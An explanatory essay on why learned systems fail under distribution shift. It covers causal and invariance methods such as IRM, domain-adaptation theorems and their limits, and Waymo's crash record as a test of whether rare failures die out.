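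A long record can contain few independent observations. If calm periods last 100 days on average and crises 25, Poudel's formula divides 2,000 days of records into ten roughly independent blocks. A bank with eight years of daily data may have learned from very few crises.

This world is ergodic because it keeps switching between the same two regimes and, over a long enough time, would visit each in its proper proportion. A learner trained on a calm stretch can still fail in it, while a learner watching the coin succeeds in a non-ergodic world. Success in both cases depends on whether the learner's experience contains information about the conditions it will face, and ergodicity is a poor guide to that.

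Poudel also tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. A measure of mismatch calculated with the actual future proportion of crisis days had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in error. When the measure was calculated from the training period alone, the correlation was only 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, so Poudel concludes that crises are easy to recognise but hard to forecast.

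These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Poudel computed the change in error by reweighting each model's calm and crisis errors with the same two crisis shares that appear in the mismatch measure, so some correlation was built in. The crisis labels also came from a statistical model of price swings, and recent price swings were among the classifier's inputs. The failure to forecast is more informative, but it concerns one simple way of forecasting markets, which are notoriously hard to predict. Poudel presents the method as a way to diagnose failures afterwards, and accepts that two regimes may be too few to describe real changes.

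The theorem is also a worst case, because it assumes that data from calm periods carry no information about which kind of crisis is possible. Real regimes often have more in common than that. A bridge obeys the same mechanics in a hurricane as on a still day, so an engineer who knows how steel responds to load can estimate what a stronger wind than any on record would do to it. A learner that finds such relations can have useful information about a regime it has never seen.

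## The argument that learning causes and invariances gives robustness

The causal argument extends the bridge engineer's reasoning to learning in general. Correlations change from one setting to another, but the mechanisms that produce them mostly stay the same, so a system that learns mechanisms should keep working where one that learns correlations fails. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give gravitation as an example. The same equations describe a falling apple and the motion of the planets, which suggests they hold far beyond the conditions in which anyone has checked them. If the argument is right, a learner does not need experience of every setting it will face, only of the mechanisms those settings share.

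### Causes, effects and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For example, one arrow might run from contact with a virus to infection, and another from infection to a cough. Suppose half the people in a town have had contact with the virus, and 40% of them are infected, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that 80% of infected people cough, and 10% of uninfected people do. Then a quarter of the town is infected, as are 73% of the people who cough. Someone who guesses that everyone with a cough is infected and everyone else is not will be right 87.5% of the time.

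Then smoke from a wildfire reaches the town, and 80% of both infected and uninfected people cough. Only 25% of those who cough are now infected, the same share as in the whole town, and the cough rule is right 35% of the time. The smoke is an intervention, an outside change that replaces the mechanism behind one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Contact still leads to infection 40% of the time, so predictions based on contact are as accurate as before.

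Predictions from contact were not very good before the smoke, however. Even people who have had contact are more likely to be healthy than infected, so the best yes-or-no rule based on contact alone is to call everyone healthy, which is right 75% of the time with or without the smoke. Predictions from the cause are therefore stable, but less sharp than predictions from the effect.

### Finding causes by looking for what stays the same

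Learners seldom know the causal graph in advance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the stability of causes as a way to find them. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, such as different towns, hospitals or experimental conditions. It assumes that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way, with the same random variation, in every environment. It has three steps:

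1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome, given those predictors, behaves the same in all environments, and discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

Suppose that a second town has smoke and that 80% of its people have had contact with the virus. The share of people infected in each town is then:

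| Group | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 34% |
| People who cough | 73% | 34% |
| People with contact | 40% | 40% |
| People with contact who cough | 84% | 40% |

People without contact have an infection rate of 10% in both towns, so grouping people by contact alone gives the same rates in both, and the method reports contact as a cause. If the towns had differed only in their smoke, the overall rate would have been 25% in both. The empty set, which contains no variables, would then have passed the test, and the method would have reported no causes.

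Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly discards a valid set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every reported variable is a true cause. This follows because whenever the set of true causes passes its test, the final list can contain only variables from that set. The method achieves this reliability by often reporting no causes, and data from a single environment gives no basis for identifying any. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 30 predictors form more than a billion sets. The guarantee no longer holds if something changes the outcome's own mechanism, as a more infectious strain of the virus would.

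### Invariant risk minimization

A list of candidate causes makes little sense for photographs, because no pixel causes an animal to be a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a network to construct its own stable features. They observe that links like the one between cows and grass vary. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% do in another's, the difference is evidence that grass is a spurious feature. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys this evidence.

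Their method, invariant risk minimization, looks for a representation of the input such that one and the same classifier, applied to that representation, is the best possible in every training environment. The practical version minimises

the sum over environments e of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

where Φ is the network's prediction and R_e its average error in environment e. The first term is what ordinary training minimises. The second is a penalty. The number w scales all the predictions up or down, so a slope of zero means that no slight rescaling would reduce the error in that environment. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

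A worked example from the paper shows how this can separate a cause from an effect. Let X₁ be a random quantity with variance s, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance s, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The learner sees two environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. Ordinary regression in the first gives the prediction 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, which relies almost entirely on the effect. For a general rule aX₁ + bX₂, the slope is zero when

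s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

This can hold for both values of s only if b is 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 always predicts zero and has a large error, so the method selects a = 1, the causal rule. If a faulty sensor reports X₂ as a million, the causal rule still works, while the ordinary rule is wrong by about 900,000.

The best-known test of the method is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. The task is to sort low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies only on the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

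| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary model scores far below the 50% that guessing would give because it has learned to rely on colour, which now usually indicates the wrong answer. Invariant risk minimization recovers most of the lost accuracy without anyone specifying that colour is unreliable.

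### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST because it had one conspicuous spurious feature. Suppose that each picture also had a coloured border that matched the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, the reverse of the rates for the digit's colour. A rule could follow the two clues when they agree and guess when they disagree. When they agree, the rule is right 97% of the time in both environments, and when they disagree, the two labels are equally likely in both, so the rule is invariant by this measure. Because it is right 85% of the time overall, a search for the most accurate invariant rule would select it over one based on the digit's shape. If both clues then matched the label only 10% of the time in deployment, the rule would be right 10% of the time. A third environment could show that the rule is not invariant,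 but a similar rule based on three spurious clues could be invariant across all three environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear rules that reflects this problem. Invariance in training carries over to all the environments they consider if the number of sufficiently different training environments is more than

d − r + d/r

where d is the number of observed features and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. With 100 features and 10 combinations, the learner needs more than 100 environments. They regard this as pessimistic, since two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for networks that are not linear.

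The practical penalty is also weaker than the original definition, because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some rules that are not invariant could pass this check and also have a low error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports experiments on variations of Colored MNIST, including some in which colour rather than the digit was the reliable feature. The practical version's failures were easier to see in those variations, so its success on the original task depends partly on which feature the designers made spurious. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cite further work from 2021 by Rosenfeld and colleagues that identified major failure cases of the method.

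Ordinary training has also been hard to beat on less artificial data. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimization, ran extensive experiments on image datasets. Nastl and Hardt report that no method designed for new domains systematically outperformed ordinary training in these experiments.

### Sixteen tasks in which causes did not help

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal argument more directly, by checking whether causes predict better in new domains than other features do. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model on some and test it on another. They used existing research to classify the features by their relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking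 as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They labeled obesity and diet "arguably causal" because diabetes also affects them.

On all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. On seven tasks, models restricted to causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Restricting models to causes also did not shrink the drop in accuracy from familiar to new domains, and often made it larger. The one clear exception was a model of hospital deaths, which lost little accuracy because it always predicted the majority outcome. Five tasks had features that were plausibly effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains on all five.

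In the eight tasks that allowed the comparison, causal training methods, including invariant risk minimization, never improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causes in only one of six tasks. In case they had sorted some features wrongly, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The few exceptions all came from predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where it helped to remove the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the result, so these exceptions don't support the argument that causal features give robustness.

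These results are consistent with the theory, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. A causal rule has the best worst-case performance if other features can change without limit, but a rule that uses all the features can do better when the changes are milder. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the causal rule's average squared error in the first environment is 10, while the ordinary rule's is 0.91. The ordinary rule gets worse as X₂ becomes noisier, but the variance of that noise has to rise from 1 to more than 12 before the causal rule does better.

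### The dispute over the benchmarks

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the datasets lacked the kind of shift under which causal features should predict better. They re-examined the three tasks where the causal models had underperformed the most. Many of the features labelled as causes, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many of the other features that relation hardly changed. A true and complete set of causes should have shown the opposite pattern. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables were affecting both the features and the outcome.

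They support this with simulated data in which one feature keeps its relation to the outcome in the test while the other features' relations reverse. A model that uses only the stable feature outperforms its competitors under this reversal, but does worse than them without it. However, the formula that generates the outcome uses both kinds of feature as inputs, so the simulation shows that stable features transfer better than unstable ones but provides little evidence about causes as such. The reply also concedes a good deal. If specialists working from published research cannot identify a stable set of causes, the theory may be correct and still give a developer little practical help.

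In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) mainly use hidden confounders to explain why measured causes may not be enough for robustness. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the features and the outcome. If its distribution differs between environments, the relation between the measured causes and the outcome can change even though every mechanism stays the same. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but environments with higher average feature values have lower average outcomes, so a model trained on all the data together learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises. Invariant risk minimization makes a similar mistake. Features that are not causes can help because they carry information about the hidden variable. In a later presentation, *When Shifts Happen*, the group compared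 feature sets using a standard method based on decision trees. Accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causes only, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features.

Another explanation applies to photographs that people have labelled. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that these labels are an effect of the image, since a person looks at the picture and then writes "cow". If people everywhere label in much the same way, the relation between image and label is a stable mechanism, and ordinary training has a good chance of learning it. Predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, for example, lacks this advantage, because the tumour causes both the X-ray's appearance and the biopsy result.

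Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, propose that in a fair test, the spurious correlations must reverse in the new domain, or at least become much weaker relative to the noise. On benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy in the familiar domain is not a strong guide to accuracy in the new one. So if the models that do best in training also do best in the new domain, the benchmark is probably a poor test of causal learning. Nastl and Hardt respond to arguments of this kind by saying that the burden of proof is on advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets where their methods succeed. They mention several candidates, including the prediction of hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system and a set of wildlife photographs on which recent results look promising.

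The 16 tasks are good evidence about the shifts that developers commonly face, such as a move from one population to another, and using every feature seems best for these. But brittleness concerns uncommon shifts that completely break a correlation, as in the smoke example. A benchmark without such shifts cannot show whether causal features would prevent the collapse, and averaging over many mild shifts would hide that benefit if it existed.

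A few labelled examples from the new setting can sometimes settle which approach to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider a learner with plenty of old data, a handful of new examples and a list of feature sets that may be invariant. In predicting skin cancer, for example, the known causes are safe to use in a population with a different skin tone, while a symptom may or may not look the same there. For linear rules, they prove that the learner can pick out the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by more than roughly

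(log of the number of candidates) / (number of new examples)

and that no method can reliably do so if the gap is much smaller. Apart from constants, a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 new examples, whereas simply comparing the candidates' scores on those examples could take 10,000. Large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the change is drastic.

### Theorems that robust agents must have causal models

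Two results from Google DeepMind address the converse question of what a robust system must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a good decision after any of a large family of interventions on its environment. They prove that such an agent must have learned a causal model of the variables that matter to its goal, because its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct one.

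The infected town illustrates the proof. A health service has to treat everyone or nobody, and treatment is worthwhile only if more than 22% of people are infected. The agent receives descriptions of a series of towns in which the share of people who have had contact with the virus, p, rises from zero to one. The infection rate is 0.1 + 0.3p, so a perfect agent begins to treat when p passes 0.4. That switching point reveals a fact about how contact leads to infection, and testing the agent with other interventions reveals the rest of the causal model. If making everybody cough never changes the agent's decision, coughing is not a cause of infection. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough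 to make good decisions after these interventions.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and it knows which intervention has taken place. Its decision must not change the environment that determines the outcome, a condition that can hold for a diagnosis but not for a robot that moves things around. The theorem allows exceptions for a few finely tuned environments, and it does not show that any existing agent is this robust.

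The result supports the pessimists, though it often encourages people who hope that robust systems will emerge from training. Records of who is infected and who coughs fit two causal graphs equally well, one in which infection causes coughing and one in which coughing causes infection. Cough medicine would cure the infection only if the second graph were right. Richens and Everitt note that training data from one setting generally cannot determine which graph is right. Robustness to all these interventions requires the right graph, so a learner with only such data needs a suitable inductive bias or luck to achieve it.

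Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. Here a world model is an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, and always has at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. Its choices then determine every such probability P with an error of at most

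√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most about 7.5 percentage points. Longer goals require a more accurate model, but an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any world model.

This theorem offers less protection against brittleness than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the agent observes everything, the number of possible states is finite and the probabilities never change, so it doesn't apply to a world that changes after training. It is also weak on rare events. For an event with probability one in a thousand, the same formula allows an error of almost five in a thousand. Richens and colleagues accept that a capable agent may not have learned such unlikely transitions, which the long-tail argument depends on.

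### What observation alone does not supply

Causal methods need data from environments that differ in the right variables. A learner whose towns have never had smoke cannot find out from its records that coughs are an unreliable sign. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) removes the need for somebody to sort the data into environments. Its method uses only the order in which the data arrived, and trains a network to find features in which a statistical detector finds no change over time. If the colour of a robot's table varies slightly during training, the network learns to ignore colour and can then cope with tables of very different colours. But if the table's colour never varies in training, the detector has no change to detect. Aaronson and colleagues' method does not need several environments, but its guarantee requires training and deployment to match on the few features that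 the rules use.

A learner that can act can also get evidence from experiments. It can give people cough medicine and see whether they recover, which would quickly distinguish the two graphs, whereas passive records might never do so. Experiments therefore solve part of the underspecification problem, which is one reason to expect more of systems that can test their guesses than of systems that only receive data. But experiments are still finite, and they show what happened where they were carried out. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

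Ordinary learning theory assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Causal learning instead assumes that the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same and that the data contain its important causes, while everything else may change. The causal assumption holds more often, and a system that relies on it can keep working during a wildfire that causes a cough-based system to fail. But finite data cannot establish that the mechanism will stay the same, and a new strain of the virus would cause both systems to fail.

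## What training and deployment must share for success to carry over

Causal methods can guarantee success in new conditions only by assuming that a mechanism stays the same. Researchers in domain adaptation study learners that train on one source of cases and work on another, and they start with the more general question of how similar the two sources must be. Much of the disagreement about brittleness is over the answer to this question and whether the sources are usually that similar in practice.

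Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard answer. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then serves a new one. Apart from a correction for limited samples, they prove that

deployment error ≤ training error + distance + joint error

The joint error is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single candidate rule achieves. Any two candidate rules disagree on some fraction of the old users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The distance is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of rules.

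Suppose the filter errs on 3% of the old email, the best joint rule errs on 1% of the old and 2% of the new, and the distance is 4 percentage points. The bound on the filter's error on the new email is then 3 + 4 + 3, or 10%. The filter and the best joint rule can disagree on the old email only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 4% of the time. On the new email they can disagree at most 4 points more often, so at most 8% of the time. The filter is wrong there only if it disagrees with the best joint rule or if that rule is wrong, which adds 2% and brings the total to at most 10%.

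A developer can estimate the distance without any labels by training a second classifier to tell the old email from the new user's. The less accurate the best such classifier is, the smaller the distance. The joint error is harder to check because it depends on the correct labels for the new user's email.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The plain rule for cats and dogs and the rule that swaps its answers when the corner pixel is yellow differ only on photographs with a yellow corner, where they always disagree. If every photograph in deployment has a yellow corner, the distance is 100 percentage points, and the bound allows any error rate, even for a network that has learned the plain rule. Aaronson and colleagues think the distance is almost never small in the cases people care about in practice.

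### When the guarantee disappears

Much work on domain adaptation assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same between training and deployment. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that this assumption cannot replace either a small distance between the training and deployment inputs or a low joint error, which requires a single model that is accurate on both.

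A version of their example uses a blood test with readings from 0 to 999. The candidate rules are cut-offs that call everyone below some reading ill and everyone else healthy. The first hospital's machine gives only odd readings and the second's gives only even ones, both spread evenly. Any range of readings therefore covers almost the same share of patients in both hospitals, and the distance is only about 0.2 percentage points. All the first hospital's patients are healthy, but the second's could all be healthy or all be ill, and the learner cannot tell which, even if it sees their readings without the diagnoses. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

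The right answer for each reading never changes between the hospitals, because no reading occurs in both. The guarantee fails because the joint error may be high. For example, if the second hospital's patients are all ill, no single cut-off does well in both places.

A low joint error is not enough either. Suppose that in the first hospital patients are ill below 700, healthy from 700 to 899 and ill again from 900. The best cut-off is 700, which is wrong about the top tenth of patients. The second hospital sees only patients with readings of 900 or more. If they are ill, the cut-off is wrong about all of them, and the developer should have given more weight to training patients in that range, a common remedy called reweighting. If they are healthy, the cut-off is right about all of them, and reweighting would do harm by causing the system to call them all ill. In either case some cut-off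 has a joint error of 20% or less, and shrinking the healthy band and the top range in proportion would bring that error as close to zero as we like. The device of odd and even readings makes both cases possible without changing the right answer for any reading.

These theorems apply to learners that have no labelled examples from deployment and no further knowledge of how the two sources are related. They don't rule out success carrying over a large distance, since the plain rule still works perfectly when the corners turn yellow. According to the same paper, adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines.

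They do cast doubt on some methods that engineers have built on the bound. One family of methods trains a network to represent the two sources so that they look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such a method fully achieves its aim, yet the deployment error is arbitrarily bad. In the blood test, for instance, a network that treated readings of 500 and 501 as the same, and likewise every other such pair, would make the two hospitals indistinguishable, but it would also discard the only difference between their patients.

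More data can help, but a learner may need a lot of it. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, that the training and deployment distributions are closely related, and that a small set of candidates contains a perfect rule for deployment. Even then, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these can be unlabelled examples from deployment, which are often easy to collect, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled ones.

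### Rare in training, common in deployment

Another way to compare two sources is to ask how much rarer an event can be in training than in deployment. Aaronson and colleagues use a ratio, ρ, for this. Consider every event that has a probability of at least ε in deployment, and divide its probability in training by its probability in deployment. The smallest value this can take is ρ. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of deployment cases must then err on at least ρε of training cases, so a learner that collects enough examples to expose errors of that size will reject it. In the earlier formula for a finite set H of candidate rules, ρε simply replaces ε:

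m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ρε)

With a million candidates, a tolerated error of 1% and 95% confidence, a learner needed about 1,700 examples when training and deployment were the same. Now suppose yellow corners appear on 5% of photographs in deployment but only 0.1% in training, and the two sources are otherwise alike. Then ρ is 1/50, and the learner needs about 84,000 examples, which many developers could still collect.

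Training can create this kind of mismatch. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Zhao describes the result as a form of covariate shift, because the language model starts to produce answers unlike those used to train the reward model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the size of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities. A style that made up one in 1,000 of the original answers, and that scores 5β more than the rest, would rise to about 13% of answers, making it about 130 times as common as in the reward model's training data.

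The formula requires infinitely many examples if ρ is zero, which happens when at least a fraction ε of deployment cases fall outside the training distribution's support. If the fraction is smaller, the guarantee still holds, because the learner can get all of those cases wrong and stay within the tolerated error. But Aaronson and colleagues accept that ρ may be zero in most of the situations that matter.

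### Agreement on the features a rule uses

A photograph has a great many features, most of them irrelevant to whether it shows a cat, so overlap on all of them is a lot to ask. The main theorem of Aaronson and colleagues requires agreement on only a few. It assumes that the true rule depends on at most k of the n features, and it covers every rule of this kind that fits the training examples. With high probability, each of these rules errs on at most a fraction ε of deployment cases, provided that training and deployment have the same distribution on the features that either the learned rule or the true rule uses. There are at most 2k of these, and all the others can change completely. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of examples needed is

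(d + k log n) / ε

where d measures how varied the rules on any k features can be. The k log n term is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter. It is small, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

The theorem holds because the learned rule's mistakes depend only on the features that it and the true rule use. If a combination of values that causes a mistake is rare in training, it is equally rare in deployment. This requires combinations of feature values to be as common in deployment as in training, and matching the frequency of each feature separately is not enough. If red digits and high digits are each as common in deployment as in training, but red went with high digits in training and goes with low ones in deployment, a rule based on colour will still fail.

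The swapping rule shows why the features the learned rule uses have to be included. It uses two features, the animal and the corner colour. If the corner is always red in training and always yellow in deployment, the rule is wrong every time, even though the animal is the only feature that matters and the mix of cats and dogs has not changed. A learner restricted to rules with one feature would have avoided the mistake.

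That restriction is an inductive bias, and it is the wrong one for the archivist's world, where yellow corners reverse the labels. The true rule there depends on corner colour, so the theorem gives no guarantee to a learner that ignores it. The theorem reduces the comparison to a short list of features, but a developer can inspect only those the learned rule uses and may not know which ones the true rule uses.

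The theorem also has versions for less tidy conditions. If the relevant features overlap only partly, with a ratio of at least r, the number of examples grows by about 1/r. If no sparse rule is perfect, the limit on deployment error becomes

(lowest possible training error + joint error) / r + ε

If the lowest training error is 3%, the joint error is 5% and r = 1/2, this is 16% plus ε. So the joint error matters here too, and estimating it still requires some correct answers from deployment.

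### Cases that training can never produce

Models that learn addition only from five-digit numbers often fail on six-digit ones. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when the cases a learner has seen determine the answers to the ones it hasn't.

A learner can provably succeed with any finite set of candidate rules, whatever the deployment distribution, if the training distribution has full support, meaning that every possible case has some chance of appearing. Any two candidates differ on at least one case, so with enough examples the learner will probably see a case that separates each pair. This may take an enormous number of examples. If two rules differ only on a case with a training probability of one in a billion, the learner needs about three billion examples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

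Without full support, learning can fail even with three candidate rules and endless data. Suppose the rules for classifying whole numbers are "yes to all", "no to all" and "yes to even numbers only". If training contains only even numbers, the first and third rules always agree, so no amount of data can show which is correct, and a learner that picks one may be wrong about every odd number in deployment. Yang and colleagues prove that for any set of three or more yes-or-no rules, some training distribution causes this problem, if there are infinitely many cases and each can occur in deployment. On any case, at least two of three such rules must give the same answer, so some pair agrees on infinitely many cases, and training can consist entirely of those. For any learner and any number of examples, at least one of the two rules, if correct, then leaves the learner with more than a fixed amount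 of error with a probability of at least one half.

They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for any set of more than two rules and any number of training cases: the cases can be divided between training and deployment so that every learner fails on at least one of the rules. This theorem needs only three candidate rules, whereas the textbook version needs a vast number.

Other divisions are harmless, even when training and deployment have no cases in common. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the true rule is a machine with at most q states, its answers on all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols determine its answers on all longer strings. For ten states and strings of 0s and 1s, that means about 524,000 strings. For some richer kinds of rule, no computer can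 calculate a sufficient length from the rule's size.

The impossibility results strengthen the logical claim, because each constructs a data source, or a split between training and deployment, that lacks exactly the evidence the learner needs. The practical claim holds only if that evidence is also missing from the splits we meet in practice, such as those between one year and the next or between one hospital and another.

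### Measuring the features that systems rely on

Researchers can measure whether training and deployment share enough for success to carry over. In a small experiment, Aaronson and colleagues used 2024 US census survey data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained on California and tested on Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a setting controlled how many the model used.

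| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

An ordinary test in California would not have distinguished the last three models, although one of them does about ten percentage points worse in Texas. The researchers also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns a model used rose at around 100 columns, roughly where accuracy in Texas stopped improving.

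This fits the theorem but does not confirm it. Aaronson and colleagues point out that they compared the columns only one at a time and did not know which features the true rule uses. The way they prepared the data may also have exaggerated the effect, because any category found only in California became a column that was zero for every Texan.

Similar measurements on deployed systems would be much more informative. A developer can test which features a system uses by altering them and checking whether its answers change. Comparing the joint distribution of those features in training and deployment requires no labels, but a sample of labelled deployment cases would help reveal relevant features that the system ignores. The practical claim would lose much of its support if the relevant features shifted little in most systems, and would gain support if systems kept coming to rely on features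 that later shifted, even after developers had tried to remove such features. The measurements would have to cover many years, because a shorter period could easily miss the rare, large shifts that cause abrupt failures.

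## Driverless cars as a test of whether rare failures die out

Driving is probably the best test of the practical claim so far. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Most of the useful evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, because other operators do not publish how far their cars drive without a human driver. A Waymo car's failures are not always failures of learning, since engineers design some of its behaviour and remote workers answer some of its queries.

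### Why rare failures take so long to measure

Suppose a car drives n miles without a failure, and each mile carries the same small, independent chance p of one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is about 3. After n clean miles, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean miles show only that failures are rarer than about one in 333 miles.

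Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016. Human drivers in the US caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total.

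The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, relays the safety engineer Philip Koopman's objection that such assumptions are normally wrong. Waymo's software, for example, changes constantly. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Despite those miles, a release the following month introduced a fault in how the cars treated school buses.

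Koopman has also argued that a heavy tail of rare surprises could limit how safe driverless cars become. Suppose two fleets each fail once per million miles. The first has ten kinds of failure, each occurring once per 10 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, each fleet will have had about 100 failures. If engineers fix every kind they have seen, the first fleet will almost stop failing, while the second fleet's failure rate will fall by about 0.1%, unless the fixes also prevent failures nobody has seen.

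Liu and Feng (2024) describe a related problem in training, which they call the "curse of rarity". Dangerous moments are so uncommon that most driving data contain almost no information about them. If one dangerous second occurs per million miles driven at 30 miles an hour, that is one second in 120 million, and a random sample of a million seconds would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

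### The average record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Its published comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so the total does not settle the question about deaths. Serious injuries are more common, however, and on these the comparison is already informative. The approximate counts are:

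| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the true average for that distance were nine, near the top of the range consistent with a count of three, the rate would still be about 85% below the human rate.

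Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

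The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it comfortably and still be worse than a careful driver in some situations. It also excludes freeways, where some of Waymo's most persistent failures have occurred. It counts only crashes, so driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the figures.

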